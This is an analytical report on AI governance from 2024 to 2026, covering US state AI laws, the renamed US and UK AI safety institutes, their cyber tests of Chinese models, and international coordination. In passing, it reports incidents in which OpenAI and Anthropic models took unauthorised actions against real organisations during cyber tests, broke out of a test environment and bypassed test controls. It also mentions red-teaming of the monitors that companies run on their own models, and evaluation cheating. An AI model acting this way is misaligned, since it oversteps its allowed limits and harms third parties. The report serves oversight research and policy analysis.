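The government's first target was Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, not a reporting law. The Colorado law was the only state AI law that Trump had singled out in his order, and the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against it in April 2026. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that Commerce's list had been due by March 11. The department's intervention appears to be the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes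 in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. The department argued that Colorado was compelling discrimination by race and sex, in breach of the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. That argument seems hard to apply to a duty to report accidents, so a suit against SB 53 would need other grounds, such as a claim that California was unlawfully regulating interstate commerce.

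During 2026, proposals in Congress changed from simply banning state AI laws to overriding them in exchange for federal rules. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a June draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. In July both backed the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reports (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Ripon Advance, 2026). These duties are much the same as those in Illinois. A Senate draft reported in September would also override state laws, but would give the federal government the power to block unsafe models (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan, 2026).

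None of these had become law by the autumn. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. At the end of that month, News From The States (2026) wrote in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* that Congress was unlikely to act on the dangers of AI before the November elections. The state laws therefore stand, though developers can reasonably be unsure how long they will last.

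### Is a move to the states real survival?

The main argument for saying yes is the reach of the state laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three states have created "what is essentially a national framework". Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers in those states put the states' combined share of the American AI market at roughly 40%. The laws' reach is probably greater than that, since anyone, including federal officials, can read a framework that a company publishes for California. The duties are also now set by statute, so a new governor cannot simply cancel them.

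Sceptics say that states may be unable to judge the reports they receive. Much of what experts know about nuclear weapons is classified, so a California official cannot easily tell whether a developer's reassurances about them are sound. California sends its reports to an office best known for handling earthquakes and wildfires, and New York sends its reports to a financial regulator. The Illinois auditors will not solve this problem, because they have to check only whether a company has complied with the act, not whether its models are dangerous.

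This objection is strong against any idea that states could replace the federal testing institute. It is weaker against the reporting laws, because BIS was not going to test models either, only send out questionnaires. Unlike a state, though, BIS could have passed the answers to people with security clearances and compared them with intelligence about foreign models or attempted thefts. BIS also meant its survey to help with defence planning, which is not a job for the states or the European Union.

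Only some of the reporting duties moved. New sponsors took up test summaries and security plans, and incident reporting is stronger than anything BIS proposed. The defence survey and the register of large clusters fit the definition of a stranded proposal.

New York and Illinois also allow federal rules to substitute for their own. New York's financial regulator can accept them for incident reports, and Illinois will treat a developer as compliant if it follows a federal standard that the state finds substantially equivalent. In July, Latham & Watkins could still only speculate about such a standard.

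## Did the renamed institutes keep doing the same work?

Both institutes still test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, much as they did in 2024, and developers still cooperate voluntarily. The American institute has otherwise changed a good deal. It lost two directors in 2026 and came under closer White House control, and its reports on individual models now cover Chinese ones. The British institute has far more money and studies more than its new name suggests.

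### Staff, money and directors in Washington

US AISI had about 30 employees in Washington and San Francisco when Trump took office, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025). The dismissals that February did less damage to it than people had feared. In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that it had narrowly avoided major cuts by DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting office.

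The US institute, now called CAISI, has remained small. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts that at about one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, which implies a UK budget of roughly $80 million.

In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte to establish the centre in law, with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that sum "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. Carson had made the same complaint about resources when Lutnick created CAISI a year earlier.

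The centre has had even more trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration removed the AI researcher Collin Burns four days after he took over. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick that many people attributed the removal to the administration's hostility towards Burns's former employer. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to Stanciuc (2026). Since then the head of NIST has also served as the centre's acting director.

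Meanwhile the White House took a larger part in running the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that in about April Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage it. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to work under Kratsios and Cairncross. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

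Critics fear that political appointees will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers. Two people familiar with the centre said that its testing and research were otherwise continuing as before.

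### Agreements with developers

US AISI's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were the model for later arrangements. The institute also made a voluntary agreement with Scale AI, which evaluates models and supplies training data, to develop tests together. A developer could then have Scale run the tests once and share the results with several countries' institutes.

CAISI kept making agreements after the renaming. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes new and expanded partnerships with both governments, including tests of Microsoft's models for national security risks. NIST also lists agreements with OpenMined, a non-profit, and with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. The agreement with the General Services Administration is meant to support evaluation when the government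 buys AI.

This list of partners is longer than the one US AISI had at the end of 2024, which fits the continuity view, but it doesn't show how much access each company gives. In July 2026 the American and British institutes tested leading closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which normally only a developer can arrange. This is one indirect sign that the access is still useful.

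### The TRAINS taskforce

US AISI had a strong national security role before it was renamed. On November 20, 2024, it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chaired. The other founding members came from the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. The members were to jointly develop evaluation methods and conduct risk assessments and red-teaming exercises.

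NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's subjects as nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, and conventional military capabilities. Raimondo, then commerce secretary, called trustworthy AI "a public safety and national security imperative". When Lutnick directed the renamed institute, CAISI, towards security seven months later, he was choosing from work it already did.

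The TRAINS taskforce carried out part of Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. Trump put the memorandum under review in January 2025, but the taskforce survived and grew. NIST left the original announcement online and added a note that the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. Membership is a rough measure of activity, since an agency can join and then do very little, but the growth is evidence against the idea that Trump's officials dismantled the institute's work.

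### From CAISI to CAISSI

Two more names changed in 2026. In late May, NIST dropped "Safety" from the name of the institute's consortium of companies, universities and other groups, making it the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST said the new name reflected "newly expanded goals", including innovation and adoption, according to The National (2026). The consortium's six task groups work on measurement and evaluation.

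CAISI later became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST still used the old name for an assessment of a model released in mid-August, and Reuters used the new one on October 12. In between, the government adopted "super intelligence", or SI, as its official term for AI. NIST had retitled its general page on AI *Super intelligence* by the end of September.

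The six tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely match the ones Lutnick announced in June 2025, with "AI" changed to "SI". The centre has not limited its work to systems far more capable than people, which is what many researchers mean by "superintelligence". The important changes in the autumn of 2026 were to the centre's management.

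### Two assessments of Chinese models

Some testing survived, as the centre's reports on Chinese models show. In July 2026 the centre published one on GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. Z.ai had released the model's weights, so anyone could download and run it.

The testers combined results from many tasks using a method inspired by item response theory, which statisticians developed for exams. The method estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of successes and failures, so it can compare models that did not all attempt the same tasks. On the resulting scale, a model that gains 400 points has ten times the odds of solving a task. For example, a 50% chance (odds of one to one) would rise to about 91% (ten to one).

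NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar in overall capabilities to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and close to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 would help an AI agent develop software exploits (ways to turn a flaw into an attack), and it refused fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models did. It seemed to resist some manipulation better than other open Chinese models, but this resistance has limited value because people who run an open model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

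The second report came from a joint test with UK AISI. It covered the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026. The institutes published their findings a week later, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights.

They used two tests. ExploitBench contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model can get towards a working attack. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps in order. This would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes).

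| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Not stated as one figure |
| Tasks in which the model could run any code it liked | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network | Not stated | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

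Completing even one attack showed that Kimi K3 could break into a small, weakly defended network by itself, given initial access and an instruction to attack. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) qualifies how far this applies to real networks. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route in that its designers had deliberately created. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is less certain than the others because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

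Both reports would have fitted the institutes' plans in 2024. The joint test also continued an earlier arrangement, since the two institutes had tested an American model together before its release late that year. The choice of subject is newer. Lutnick told CAISI to compare American systems with those of adversaries, and the Kimi K3 report does so directly.

### Did the American centre stop publishing?

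On June 9, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while they implemented EO 14409, Trump's order on early access to frontier models. Gizmodo connected the instruction to a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see. Three weeks later Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, published a letter asking Kratsios and Cairncross to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In November the Associated Press wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing its research altogether.

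NIST and its centre kept publishing after the reported instruction. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports came out in July, and NIST later posted an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. In October NIST and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, working with the NSA, issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train or test AI agents. On November 24 the centre asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Such measurements matter for biological weapons, where the important comparison is what a novice can do with and without a model.

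NIST's list of the centre's work since June 2025 contains assessments of models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, but no similar report on an American model. American models appear mainly as a standard of comparison.

There could be an innocent reason. The Chinese models are mostly open, so the centre can study them without permission, while American developers lend it their closed models under agreements that may protect trade secrets. But confidentiality does not make publication impossible, since the institutes published results from a pre-release test of an American model in 2024. The centre now tells the public less about how dangerous American models are than the 2024 agreements had promised.

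The October guidance is also evidence on whether the centre's work narrowed. Lutnick's June 2025 instructions had left out the danger that a model might evade human control, at least for American models. According to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026), the ten practices concern agents that work on long tasks with little human supervision, especially unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment in July. The centre thus returned to part of the omitted subject after real incidents, under the heading of incident response.

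### Britain after the renaming

Kyle announced in February 2025 that UK AISI would get a criminal misuse team and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's earlier publications partly support his claim that these had always been its priorities. In May 2024 it described tests of leading models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, their ability to act as agents, and the strength of their safeguards. None of those tests was about bias. The institute had also released Inspect, free software for evaluating language models, and coordinated the interim version of Bengio's scientific report. However, these were only one round of tests, and the 2023 plan did include work on bias.

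UK AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* under its new name. The report was the institute's first public analysis of trends across the models it had tested, and it covers two years of evaluations starting in November 2023. It presents the work from before and after the February 2025 renaming as a single series, which would have been difficult if the institute had also changed what it measured.

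The rest of its research is harder to fit under "security". In late 2025 UK AISI began a partnership with Google DeepMind on three subjects:

- chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, looking for signs of deception or harmful plans
- "socio-affective alignment", or how a model's social and emotional relationship with its users affects them
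- AI's effects on economic activity

An institute concerned only with criminals and hostile states would have little reason to study the last two. The view that the British programme narrowed is therefore too strong for the programme as a whole, though it is right about discrimination, which none of these projects addresses.

In July 2026 UK AISI reported on two problems that affect all testing. The first was cheating, where a model passes an evaluation without doing the task properly, which CAISI's researchers have also written about. The second was whether the monitors that AI companies run on their own models can be fooled. UK AISI's Control Red Team attacks those monitors to find weaknesses. This is research on loss of control, which the press release about the institute's new name did not mention.

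### A British test that reached real people

During the institute's cyber tests, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that the institute disclosed this on August 4 and changed its testing procedures. The institute saw "a shift in the risk landscape", because agents can cause harm when operating by themselves as well as when people misuse them.

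Testing dangerous capabilities is the institutes' core activity, and the incident is a warning that government tests realistic enough to be informative can cause the kind of incident they are meant to prevent.

### What stopped

Neither institute appears to have formally withdrawn finished guidance. The losses were mostly in unfinished work, discarded subjects and people.

- **Guidance on misuse.** In January 2025 US AISI issued a second draft of its guidelines for preventing the misuse of powerful models. NIST's list shows no final version. CAISI went on to publish later documents in the same series, including NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, so the misuse guidelines look dormant.
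- **Synthetic content.** Elizabeth Kelly, US AISI's first director, made watermarking a priority in 2024, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. A watermark is a hidden signal that identifies text or images as AI-generated. The subject is not among CAISSI's six tasks.
- **Propaganda and censorship.** House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) says that CAISI stopped publishing findings on how Chinese models manipulate content.
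- **Bias and freedom of speech.** UK AISI gave these up by ministerial decision.
- **Leadership.** The American centre has had no permanent director since July 2026, and the Associated Press reports other departures.

The loss of the propaganda findings is the strangest item here. The change from safety to security cannot explain it, because "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems is still on CAISI's list of tasks. Exposing Chinese censorship would also seem to suit an administration that criticizes both China and censorship. Khanna connected the loss to the lack of a permanent director, which is plausible but hard to confirm.

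### No power to demand a model

The continuity view is strongest on legal powers, because the institutes had no power to compel developers to hand over models before the renaming and still have none. UK AISI relies on its partnership with Google DeepMind and on the British government's memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, in which the companies commit to working with it. Parliament does not appear to have made this cooperation a legal duty, although the government was still promising binding rules for the most powerful systems in February 2025.

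In the United States, CAISI still refers to voluntary agreements when it describes its work. The testing framework that the White House completed in August 2026 is also voluntary, and the administration had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Obernolte's bill would make it harder for a commerce secretary to close the centre by announcement, but a statute and a budget would not by themselves oblige any company to cooperate with the centre.

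The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has stronger powers under export-control law. On June 12, 2026, it used the Export Control Reform Act to require a licence for the public distribution of Anthropic's new model. Representative Liccardo's office (2026) published a letter to Lutnick that called this a significant new use of the law. Commerce could therefore restrict the release of a model that its own testers had no right to examine. A developer may still refuse testing, but it now has to consider how the department's export-control officials might respond.

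## International coordination: what lost its sponsors and what kept them

Most of the international work governments had planned by the end of 2024 was still going two years later, often without American support. Britain kept the scientific report and the network of safety institutes running. The United Nations set up a panel of scientists and a dialogue among governments. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. The clearest loss was a promise ministers made at Seoul to work out when the risk from a frontier model becomes too severe.

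### The promise ministers made at Seoul

A risk threshold is a level of danger at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Applying one requires judging how likely a model is to cause harm and how much harm is acceptable, whereas applying a compute threshold requires only knowing the size of the training run.

In May 2024 the ministers at Seoul planned to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". Their two examples of dangerous capabilities were a model's ability to give meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and its ability to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. In their statement, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published in full, the ministers expressed "the ambition of developing proposals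 for consideration" before the summit in France, less than nine months away.

In its press release, the UK government described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". This slightly overstated the ministers' commitment, because they had promised each other proposals rather than an agreement and had not called the thresholds "shared".

No government appears to have published a proposal by the deadline, though specialists had given governments ideas to choose from, which Kingdon calls "alternatives". The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, urged governments to agree in Paris that the world needed standardised thresholds and to start with interim ones. The OECD had surveyed experts and held a public consultation.

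At the summit itself, UK AISI and the OECD's AI unit held a meeting on thresholds with experts from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office, a few other organisations, and the nuclear and aviation industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a summary on the OECD's website, explains why they found the subject hard. The US Federal Aviation Administration can require that the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing stay below one in a billion per flight hour. But frontier models are new, they keep changing, and people use them for almost anything, so nobody has comparable data on how often they fail. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

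Developers usually avoid the problem by setting capability thresholds, which they can check with tests. Several participants pointed out that these are hard to translate into risk thresholds. A test may show that a model answers virology questions as well as an expert, but not how much more likely an attack has become.

The meeting left open how to measure each kind of threshold, how to build consensus, and what to do when a model crosses a threshold. The organisers invited anyone working on these questions to write to the British technology department.

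This is the clearest stranded proposal in the international record. It had sponsors and a deadline, and nobody rejected it on its merits. The experts in Paris described obstacles but wanted the work to continue. UK AISI can keep studying thresholds but cannot negotiate them with other governments. California's officials came closest to the original idea in November 2026, when they recommended that the state set baseline safety standards itself, but these would be a single state's standards.

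### What the companies delivered

The companies' pledge at Seoul was firmer because it committed each company to publishing a safety framework, with thresholds for intolerable risk, by the French summit. The text in AGORA also includes a standard for judging the result: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. These totals come from the December 2025 version of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of the published frameworks kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

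| | Original 16 | Four later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework for severe risks | 10 | 2 (Magic, Nvidia) |
| Published something narrower | 2 (IBM, Samsung) | 0 |
| Published no framework | 4 (Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI) | 2 (01.AI, MiniMax) |

The Midas Project (2025), the watchdog that later accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, applied a stricter test. It checked whether each of the original 16 companies had fulfilled every part of the pledge by February 10, 2025, and found that ten had not, including Meta and xAI, both of which METR counts as having published something. It gave six companies an F and its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, divides the same results into six companies that fully complied, four that partly complied and six that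 fell short.

The deadline seems to have prompted the companies that took it seriously to announce frameworks. In a November 2025 update on safeguards, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks, over half of them announced that year. But METR had already listed 12 in March. If these are the same companies, at least seven announced a framework in the first three months of 2025, around the time of the summit, and no new company did so between then and November, perhaps because those that had missed the deadline had little reason to hurry.

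*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by late 2025. The French company Mistral had not published one either, although France hosted the summit at which it was due.

The frameworks that companies did publish are hard to hold them to. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of them on 65 weighted criteria, covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. The scores were low, which the researchers say may be natural in a young field, since they took some of their criteria from industries such as aviation that have managed risk for decades. More seriously, they found that the commitments are often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept them, which fails the standard the companies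 had accepted at Seoul.

This half of the Seoul plan still found new sponsors. California, New York and Illinois now require large developers to publish a framework, and signatories of the EU's code must give one to the AI Office. Companies still choose their own thresholds under these rules, so the question that ministers had promised to work on remains unsettled.

### The network of safety institutes

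Ten founding members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on November 21, 2024, two weeks after the American election. Leaders had proposed the network at Seoul. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). US AISI became the chair.

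The American, British and Singaporean institutes had already run a joint pilot test on one of Meta's Llama models, partly to see whether different testers would get the same results. Small differences in how testers word a question or score an answer can change the result. Later exercises covered other languages and, in 2025, the risk that AI agents might leak sensitive information, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Nine of the ten founding members took part in the test of agents, all but the United States.

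In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* that Britain's institute had become coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change of focus to the group's "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". The renaming came half a year after Lutnick took "safety" out of the American institute's name, and a name without the word would have been easier for Washington to accept. The meeting's location is only weak evidence that the Americans were still interested, because many AI researchers were in San Diego that week for a large conference.

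The members have since met in Seoul and produced a document on best practice in evaluation, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The institute now justifies the work partly as a way to increase adoption, arguing that people will trust and use AI only if they understand why it behaves as it does.

The network is therefore a recast proposal that has kept its central activity, joint work on testing, but has a narrower stated purpose. At Seoul, leaders had also suggested monitoring AI harms and safety incidents, and sharing information about the capabilities and risks of particular models. The new name covers neither. Both would have been useful in the summer of 2026, when models from two American companies attacked real organisations during tests, one of which was run by the network's coordinator.

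### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley asked for a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, and Bengio agreed to lead it. He and his colleagues published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full version in January 2025, in time for the Paris summit, where it got little attention. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, the organisers relegated discussion of the report to a back room.

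The authors issued two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025 and a second full edition in February 2026, ahead of the New Delhi summit. They concluded that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially, and that methods for managing them were improving but still insufficient.

The International AI Safety Report series survived because of British support. The British government commissioned the report, and UK AISI houses its secretariat, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Its funding and staff therefore did not depend on any summit's decisions.

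The way the report is written also protects its authors. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the independent experts who write the report have full discretion over its content. In the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary line by line. A government that dislikes the AI report can withhold its support but cannot delay the text.

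The United States backed the report's first edition but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed. China and the EU continued to support it. The loss of US backing may make it easier for American officials to ignore the findings, but it did not delay publication, and more than 100 experts still contributed.

### A treaty or an international agency

Before 2025, a proposed international agency for AI had prominent supporters, but no major government was among them. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was sympathetic. In September 2024 an advisory body he had appointed decided against recommending an agency for the time being, but accepted that one might become necessary if the risks grew.

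The advisers came closer than anyone else has to judging the idea of an agency on its merits, and they postponed it without rejecting it. They preferred a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, both of which the UN later created.

The Paris summit disappointed supporters of binding rules. A column in the Deccan Herald argued that the summit should have turned the companies' voluntary commitments into requirements and set a deadline for binding international law. It also called for clear levels of capability that would trigger further audits.

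The campaign then moved towards "red lines", uses or behaviours of AI that every country would prohibit. In September 2025 the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa presented a call for such limits during the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people, including several other Nobel laureates, had signed it and asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. A month later the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

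Red lines avoid part of the problem that the experts discussed in Paris, because a government doesn't need to estimate a probability to ban an AI system from launching nuclear weapons. Other proposed limits, such as a ban on models that copy themselves, would still need agreed tests and a way to inspect developers in other countries.

No major government appears to have proposed a treaty on frontier models, with less than a month left before the campaigners' deadline. But the idea gained public supporters in the two years when the politics were least favourable to it.

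### The United Nations and the Council of Europe

UN member states agreed in September 2024 to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it, and the General Assembly established both in August 2025. The panel has 40 members from every region and is co-chaired by Bengio and Ressa. Bengio also leads the other main international assessment of AI.

The panel published its preliminary report on July 1, 2026, days before governments were due in Geneva for the first dialogue. It covers seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety, so it is much broader than the *International AI Safety Report*. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio's warning that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. In September, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, the panel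 warned that safeguards were "unravelling", according to IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026).

The United States opposed all this. Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that Washington rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. When the General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American vote had no practical effect, because the Assembly decides by majority and the panel has no power over any company or country.

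The Council of Europe's AI convention had American support at first. The Biden administration helped negotiate it and signed it the day it opened for signature, in September 2024, as did Britain and the EU. The convention is strictest about governments' own use of AI and gives each country more freedom in how it deals with private companies, which made it easier for the United States to accept.

A country that signs a convention is not bound by it until it ratifies, and there is no sign that Trump's administration intends to ratify this one. The convention can take effect without the United States, because it needs only five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, to which the United States does not belong. But the convention does not deal specifically with frontier models, so its survival does little for the Seoul agenda.

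### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first high-level talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. At the summit, Kim and Chan mentioned the talks as one of several new efforts to govern AI. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Academics and former officials from both countries also met unofficially, and some of their meetings included crisis simulations. ITU describes these unofficial meetings as essential where governments could not talk openly.

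The official talks had no obvious successor in 2025, but they resumed in September 2026 with new sponsors. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, and Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he was open to discussing "shared risks". China's commerce ministry announced afterwards that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI within their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, when Trump received Xi at the White House, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

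The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported that officials then discussed making AI cooperation one of the results of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen in November. A week before that meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, and to warn each other directly of serious incidents. Trump was less enthusiastic, and in September had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

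After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This covers far more than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control", because someone who approves an AI system's list of targets without time to read it is still involved.

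The alert channel is also vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after a warning. To use it, a government would have to admit to a rival that its own model had gone wrong, and fear of embarrassment could lead it to decide that an incident was not serious enough to report.

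In the 2026 Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What the China-US AI dialogue should discuss next"), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued that the two countries should discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Ministers at Seoul had been working on the same question without China.

### Paris or Washington?

One explanation for what happened to the Seoul agenda is that France squandered it by turning a safety summit into a showcase for investment. A competing explanation is that the United States would have ended it whichever country hosted the summit.

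| Plan | Main sponsor in late 2024 | Main sponsor in late 2026 | Did it need the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared risk thresholds | 27 countries and the EU | None | Not legally, but most of the leading developers are American |
| Network of institutes | United States, as chair | Britain, as coordinator | No |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Britain | Britain | No |
| Treaty or agency for frontier AI | No major government | No major government, it seems | Yes, and China too |
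| UN panel and dialogue | UN member states | UN member states | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Council of Europe | Council of Europe | No |
| US-China talks | Biden and Xi | Trump and Xi | Yes |

There is considerable evidence that France neglected the safety promises made at earlier summits. Before the Paris summit, GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* warned that the credibility of the whole series depended on keeping the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul, and asked for progress updates on the companies' safety frameworks, the scientific report and the network. RUSI found that the organisers had "excised" the discussion of risk, and that companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that summit chief Anne Bouverot had dismissed existential risks as "science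 fiction", and concludes that the summit ignored the Seoul promises entirely.

The timing also counts against the American explanation. Ministers were supposed to have proposals ready before the summit, and Biden was in office for eight of the nearly nine months they had. Officials may have become discouraged after the November election, but they had had more than five months by then. The 26 other countries and the EU could have continued without Washington. The EU's AI Act shows that a large market can impose obligations on American developers whether or not their government approves.

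American policy better explains what happened next. The Trump administration withdrew its support from the scientific report and voted against the UN panel, and France's handling of the summit had little to do with either decision. The administration refused to sign even the mild Paris statement, so a host that had pushed for thresholds would almost certainly have failed to get its signature too.

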